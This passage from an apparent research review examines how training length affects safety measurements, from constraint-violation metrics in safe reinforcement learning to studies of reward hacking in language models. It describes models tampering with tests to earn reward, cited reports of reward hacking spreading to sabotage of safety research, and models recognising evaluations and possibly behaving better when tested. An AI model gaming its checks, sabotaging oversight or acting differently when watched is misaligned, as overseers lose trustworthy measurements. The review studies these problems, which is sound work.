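These measures can rank two methods differently. The table shows invented cost curves for two methods over ten epochs, with a cost limit of 25.

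| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Method A | 85 | 65 | 45 | 35 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Method B | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Method A starts out dangerous but settles below the limit, while method B keeps crossing the limit by a small amount.

| Measure | Method A | Method B | Better method |
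|---|---:|---:|---|
| Final cost | 22 | 30 | A |
| Cumulative violation | 0.52 | 0.10 | B |
| Violation frequency after 30% of the budget | 14% | 57% | A |
| Time to recover (epochs) | 4 | 1 | B |

If training had stopped after nine epochs, method B would also have had the lower final cost, 20 compared with method A's 22. Method A's violation frequency looks good partly because the count leaves out its three worst epochs.

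The average time to recover also leaves out any violation still in progress when the budget runs out. Method B is above the limit at that point, so its last violation is not counted, and nobody knows how long it would have lasted. A method that broke the limit once and never recovered would have no recovery time to average.

Cumulative violation is an average, so it depends on the length of the run. If method A trained for ten more epochs at a cost of 22, its cumulative violation would fall from 0.52 to 0.26, even though the earlier violations would still have happened. Researchers comparing runs of different lengths should therefore also report the total excess cost.

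### Violations that final scores miss

Tomilin and colleagues calculated cumulative violation for four methods on the easiest version of each task. On Humanoid Velocity, in which a humanoid robot has to move forward without going too fast, all four finished within the limit, but three had exceeded it during training. The fourth, FOCOPS, never exceeded it but barely learned the task, so this may be another case of an agent staying safe because it performs poorly.

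P3O's cumulative violation on this task was above 1, so its average excess over the whole run was more than 25 units of cost per episode. It also had the highest cumulative violation on four of the five other tasks where any method broke the limit. But P3O learned fastest on average. Its reward efficiency, which compares the average return during training with the best final return of any constrained method, was 0.59, while PPO-Lag's was 0.51.

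PPO-Lag also had similar final scores to a variant that adjusts the penalty weight partly according to how the cost is changing, but the variant had lower cumulative violation on every task where either method broke the limit. We would expect this if the variant reduces oscillation in the penalty weight.

Belouadah and colleagues trained agents on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks for 10 million steps, or 500 epochs, with five seeds per method. Their count of violations covers the last 350 epochs. The table compares PPO-Lag with CSPO on four of the tasks:

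| Task | Epochs above the limit: PPO-Lag | Epochs above the limit: CSPO | Epochs to recover: PPO-Lag | Epochs to recover: CSPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PointGoal | 112 | 66 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| PointButton | 83 | 104 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Ant | 122 | 123 | 14.0 | 5.2 |
| Hopper | 83 | 13 | 20.7 | 2.3 |

CSPO recovered faster on all nine tasks, but it spent fewer epochs above the limit on only seven. On PointButton, its violations were shorter but more frequent. Both differences on this task are small compared with the variation between runs.

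The measures conflict more clearly in a comparison with CUP on the Humanoid task. CUP was above the limit in fewer epochs than CSPO (36 versus 101), but it took longer to recover on average (6.3 epochs versus 4.9).

PPO-Lag's result on PointGoal shows how averaging can hide oscillation. Its average cost over the last 100 epochs was 22, so it passed the test, but its cost was above the limit in almost a third of the 350 epochs. Someone who deployed the policy from a single epoch could easily have picked an unsafe one.

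An agent can also recover by giving up on its task, so Belouadah and colleagues compare its return before and after each recovery. On Hopper, PPO-Lag agents kept 82% of their return on average, while CSPO agents kept all of it. This makes it less likely that CSPO recovered quickly on Hopper by giving up on the task.

### Safe learning and safe policies

Final cost indicates whether the finished policy is safe enough to use. This is the relevant measure if training takes place in a simulator, where a collision harms nobody. Wagner and colleagues explicitly assume this and do not study safety during training. Even then, the result applies only to the policy they evaluated, and an earlier or later checkpoint may behave differently.

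Cumulative violation measures safety during training, which matters if a physical robot trains among people or fragile equipment. A low final cost does not undo damage the robot has already done. Conversely, a robot may cause little damage during training and still end up with an unsafe policy, as with method B in the example.

Cumulative violation is still an incomplete measure of harm during training. Tomilin and colleagues calculate it from separate evaluations of the policy, so it may miss the cost of exploratory actions. It also ignores costs within the limit, so an agent with a steady cost of 24 scores zero. For a physical robot, the total cost across all training episodes would be more informative.

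Violation frequency and time to recover describe how stable safety is from one epoch to the next. If the count covers only the later part of training, violation frequency estimates the chance that stopping at an arbitrary point in that part yields an unsafe policy. Time to recover matters most if the agent keeps learning while in use, because it indicates how long people would be exposed to a policy that had become unsafe.

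An experiment by Tomilin and colleagues shows that getting a better final policy can conflict with staying safe during training. They trained agents with ordinary PPO for half of the budget and then switched to a safety method. On the hardest version of Walker Pathway, in which a two-legged robot has to step around hazards, this worked better than using the safety method from the start. Agents trained only with the safety method became too cautious and stayed far below the cost limit. But the agents that switched had trained without any safety constraint for 250 million steps, which might be acceptable in a simulator but not with a real robot.

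## Unwanted behaviour that appears with longer training

Safety benchmarks assign costs to known kinds of unwanted behaviour. Other training runs may have no list of such behaviour, and the reward itself may encourage it. Reward hacking means earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. For example, a language model trained to write programs may earn full marks by tampering with the tests. Such behaviour can be absent for hundreds of steps and then become dominant, so a short run may miss it.

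### Finding the exploit, then repeating it

Training can only reinforce an exploit after the model has produced it. Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the reward, and each optimiser step uses 16 answers to each of 16 questions. Each step has a 2.5% chance of containing the exploit, so the exploit will first appear after about 40 steps on average. With 64 answers per question, it will take about 10.

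GRPO then strengthens the exploit. If one answer in a group of 16 earns the reward and the other 15 fail, the successful answer's advantage is about 3.9. If half the group succeeds, each successful answer's advantage is only 1. GRPO therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on questions that the model cannot solve honestly. As the exploit becomes more likely, later groups contain more examples of it, and its growth can accelerate.

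Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted exploits to see how long a model would take to find them. They trained Qwen3-4B with rewards from a second language model that judged its answers. Answers with a particular feature, such as self-praise, earned a bonus. They recorded the score with and without the bonus. They considered hacking to have begun at the step when the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed a threshold. The table shows three runs on an instruction-following dataset.

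| Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| A specific format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary learning reinforces such features along with the good answers, so the model finds the bonus sooner. The same pattern held on a health dataset, but six runs are weak evidence for a general rule.

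Hacking would have appeared in none of the three runs within a budget of 100 steps, and in one within 200. The onset also depends on the thresholds, and for the format bonus it ranged from step 301 to step 443 across 12 choices of thresholds. Hacking never appeared in two further runs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model might have needed many more steps to find those exploits, but the runs cannot confirm this or rule it out.

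### A formula for overoptimisation

Reward hacking can also develop gradually when the reward only approximates what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how the true reward changes as a model optimises such an approximation. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons between pairs of answers. They then used PPO to train language models to score well on a smaller reward model, and checked the answers with the large one.

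They measured how far training had moved a model by its KL divergence from the starting model:

KL = average of ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

The average is over answers from the trained model. The KL divergence is zero if the two models are identical. At a divergence of 9, a typical answer is about 8,000 times as likely under the trained model as under the starting one.

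With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The starting model has a reward of zero, and α and β depend on the reward model. The slope of the curve is α − β ln d − β. Setting it to zero gives the peak, and setting the bracket in the formula to zero shows where the whole gain has gone:

- the true reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1)
- it returns to the starting level at d = exp(α/β).

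For α/β = 3, the peak is at 7.4 and the return to zero at 20.1.

| d | KL divergence | True reward (multiples of β) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.7 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 7.4 |
| 15 | 225 | 4.4 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |

A study that stopped at d = 3 would show only improvement. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty on divergence, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d, its square root, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the model reached d = 3 after 1,000 steps, the improvement would peak after about 2,500 steps and disappear after about 6,700.

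Larger reward models had a smaller β, which postpones the decline. With α fixed, reducing β by a seventh would move the peak from 7.4 to 12.2. The size of the trained model mattered less, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. The setting was also artificial, because one reward model was used in place of human judgement. The experiment therefore did not cover errors in human judgement itself, such as a preference for answers that only look right.

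### Later tests of the formula

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality, but that a quadratic curve in d fits about as well. If both curves peak at d = 7.4, the quadratic returns to zero at d = 14.8 and the 2022 formula at d = 20.1. The estimate of how quickly further training does damage can therefore depend on which formula is used.

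The 2022 study didn't find a clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

Once K, the distance from the starting model, exceeds roughly ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, increasing K further no longer raises the achievable gain and risks overoptimisation. More data postpones this point, but only slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons doubles ln M and raises the limit on the gain by about 40%.

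Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with reward models of three sizes, and the rule explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. They chose or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training it by reinforcement learning, so their results support the link between data and achievable gain but don't show at which training step a real run would reach its peak.

### Hacking rates along training runs

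*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the largest set of step-by-step measurements, from 325 runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters learned to solve programming problems. In most runs, the prompt mentioned but didn't show a function that would test the solution. A model could write its own version of the function and earn the full reward by passing its own test. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the answers were hacks.

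A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach this point sooner. The onset also varied between repeated runs with the same settings. Using the median onset of five runs to predict that of five others gave an average error of 23.5%, so a single run does not reliably predict when hacking will begin in another.

The SimHack simulator predicts when reward hacking will begin without running the training. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that an answer is correct, a hack or neither. In each simulated step, it samples answers from these probabilities, calculates their advantages as in GRPO, and adjusts the probabilities for all problems. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted the median onset for eight training set-ups of the larger one, with an average error of 11.3%.

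That average includes one set-up, with a low learning rate, on which both the simulator and the real runs had zero error. Without this set-up, SimHack's average error is 12.9%. Runs that never reach the threshold count as reaching it at their last step, so a perfect prediction is easy if no run starts hacking. This counting rule also hides the difference between a model that would have begun hacking soon afterwards and one that never would. The learning rate fell during each run, so the final steps gave little evidence of which was which.

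Other experiments show different paths:

- In *LIFT* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B learned from a reward that checked only whether answers met formal requirements, such as nested quotation marks. The share of answers that scored well with fewer than 30 words was 28.5% at step 180 and 38% at step 390, when it was still rising. With a different training set and reward, it stayed at 0%.
- In *Countdown-Code* (2026), hacking rates started near zero, and most of the larger models learned to exploit the reward within 100 steps. Two Qwen models ended above 96%. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, even after imitating examples that included hacks.

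In both cases, the outcome depended on more than the number of steps, so a training length that is safe for one model or reward may not be safe for another.

In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) train agents on tasks where hacking is the best strategy under the reward. In their simplest simulation of a tutoring system, the agent receives a reward of 1 for an activity that engages the student without teaching anything, and 0.6 for one that teaches. After 20,000 episodes of unconstrained training, it chose the activity that taught nothing with a probability of 0.999. In a longer task with five concepts to teach, the probability was 0.932 after 200,000 episodes. These agents were close to the optimum for their reward, and more training would only have made the hacking more reliable.

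Reward hacking may also lead to other unwanted behaviour. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on exploitable programming tasks from the company's own training (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, November 2025). When the model began to hack, other misbehaviour that the training had not rewarded also increased, including attempts to sabotage safety research. The documents made the exploits easier to find, so the experiment is weak evidence of how long a model without them would take to begin hacking.

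A model can also become more likely to recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. Researchers usually detect it in the model's written reasoning, so part of the increase could come from the model writing down its suspicions more often rather than having more of them. Such a rise still complicates safety tests, because if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured hacking rate may fall while its behaviour elsewhere stays the same or gets worse.

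### Why a flat reward curve can hide a change

A correct program and a successful hack receive the same reward, so the average reward doesn't show how the model earned it. The table shows an invented run in which either one receives a reward of 1 and anything else receives 0.

| Step | Correct answers | Hacks | Average reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 60% | 0% | 0.60 |
| 400 | 59% | 1% | 0.60 |
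| 600 | 30% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 800 | 5% | 94% | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 98% | 0.99 |

The reward curve is flat between steps 200 and 400, when the model has just found the exploit. Someone using a rule that stops training at a plateau might end the run there and report that the model is well behaved. The reward then rises as the model gets worse at programming. When it levels off again, almost all of the model's solutions are hacks, and the few genuine ones continue to become rarer.

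Wang and colleagues detected this kind of divergence by recording the score without the bonus, which stalled or fell while the reward used in training kept climbing. On a separate test of instruction following, the starting model scored 31.7. Training without a bonus raised this to 33.3, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 23.7. To find out whether behaviour has settled, researchers therefore need a measure that the training doesn't reward.

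A behaviour that has no effect on the reward can drift for even longer. Gao and colleagues note that a model can move away from its starting point without changing either the approximate or the true reward. Evaluation awareness could change in this way if recognising a test earned no extra reward, and the reward curve would not show the change.

### Equal steps, equal reward or equal divergence

Two models may differ in how often they hack simply because one is further along. Suppose models A and B both follow the 2022 formula with α/β = 3, but A moves away from its starting point twice as fast.

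| Steps | A: d | A: true reward | B: d | B: true reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 6 | 7.2 | 3 | 5.7 |
| 2,500 | 15 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 7.4 |

A looks better than the other model after 1,000 steps and much worse after 2,500, but the two are identical at equal divergence. Comparing models after the same number of steps therefore confounds how fast a model changes with what it changes into.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on programming tasks without a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, had a hacking rate of 49.8% when tested with the same instructions as in training. A stronger penalty reduced hacking but also kept accuracy within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. At equal steps the penalised model seems safer, but it has learned little, like the robots that avoided hazards by barely moving.

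Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had a similar effect to stopping training early. The true reward depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and strengthening the penalty did not measurably improve it at a given distance. They caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

Comparing methods at equal KL divergence can also mislead, because some methods need less divergence than others to improve the reward. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, improved the reward with far less divergence than reinforcement learning and also overoptimised at a lower divergence. They advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, since a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behaviour and a large change may not affect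 the reward.

Matching models by the reward used in training made the two methods look more alike. It is also useful for comparing how models earn the same score. If two models both pass 80% of the automatic tests, but one solves 80% of the problems while the other solves 50% and cheats on 30%, the second has the greater tendency to hack. This comparison leaves out how long each model took to reach that score, and it cannot show what either would do with further training. Researchers who record steps, reward and divergence at every checkpoint can match models by each of the three using the same runs.

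### Declining risks and other causes

Unsafe behaviour can also decrease with training, as SafeLife's side effects did early on. Training can remove a hack if the designers know about it and include it in the objective. In Olukola and Rahimi's simplest task, their constrained method violated the limits early on, then brought the probability of hacking down to 0.0004. A short run would have made this method look worse than it was. But in the task with five concepts, the probability was still 0.30 at the end and varied widely between seeds.

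Tasks often change during a run, so when a behaviour increases, the number of steps may not be the cause. Deng and colleagues found that presenting easy problems first made hacking appear earlier than many other orders did. They suggest that honest solutions are rare on the hard problems at the end, so hacks face less competition from them. In such a run, training length and difficulty rise together, and a curve of the behaviour over training can't separate their effects on its own.

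The order of the problems can create an apparent trend even when the model doesn't change. Suppose a fixed model hacks 10% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones. If all the easy problems come first, its measured hacking rate jumps from 10% to 60% halfway through, whereas in random order it stays near 35%. Deng and colleagues measured hacking on the problems used at each step, so part of any change in their sorted runs may come from which problems were used.

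Using SimHack, they picked four orders of the training problems that they expected to postpone hacking. In real training runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four simpler ones. That is a large effect for a change only to the order of the problems, but delaying hacking is not the same as preventing it. The same caution applies to the method in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which restricts the direction of the updates and delays the use of shortcuts on maths problems. If the budget ends before the delayed onset, a method that postpones hacking will look the same as one that prevents it.

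Training several runs with the problems in different random orders, and testing every checkpoint on the same fixed set of problems, helps separate the effect of training length from the effect of the tasks. Training length is a more likely explanation if hacking appears at a similar step in every run, while the order matters more if hacking appears whenever a run reaches the hard problems. Repeating the runs with the loophole closed would show how much the behaviour changes when hacking earns no reward.
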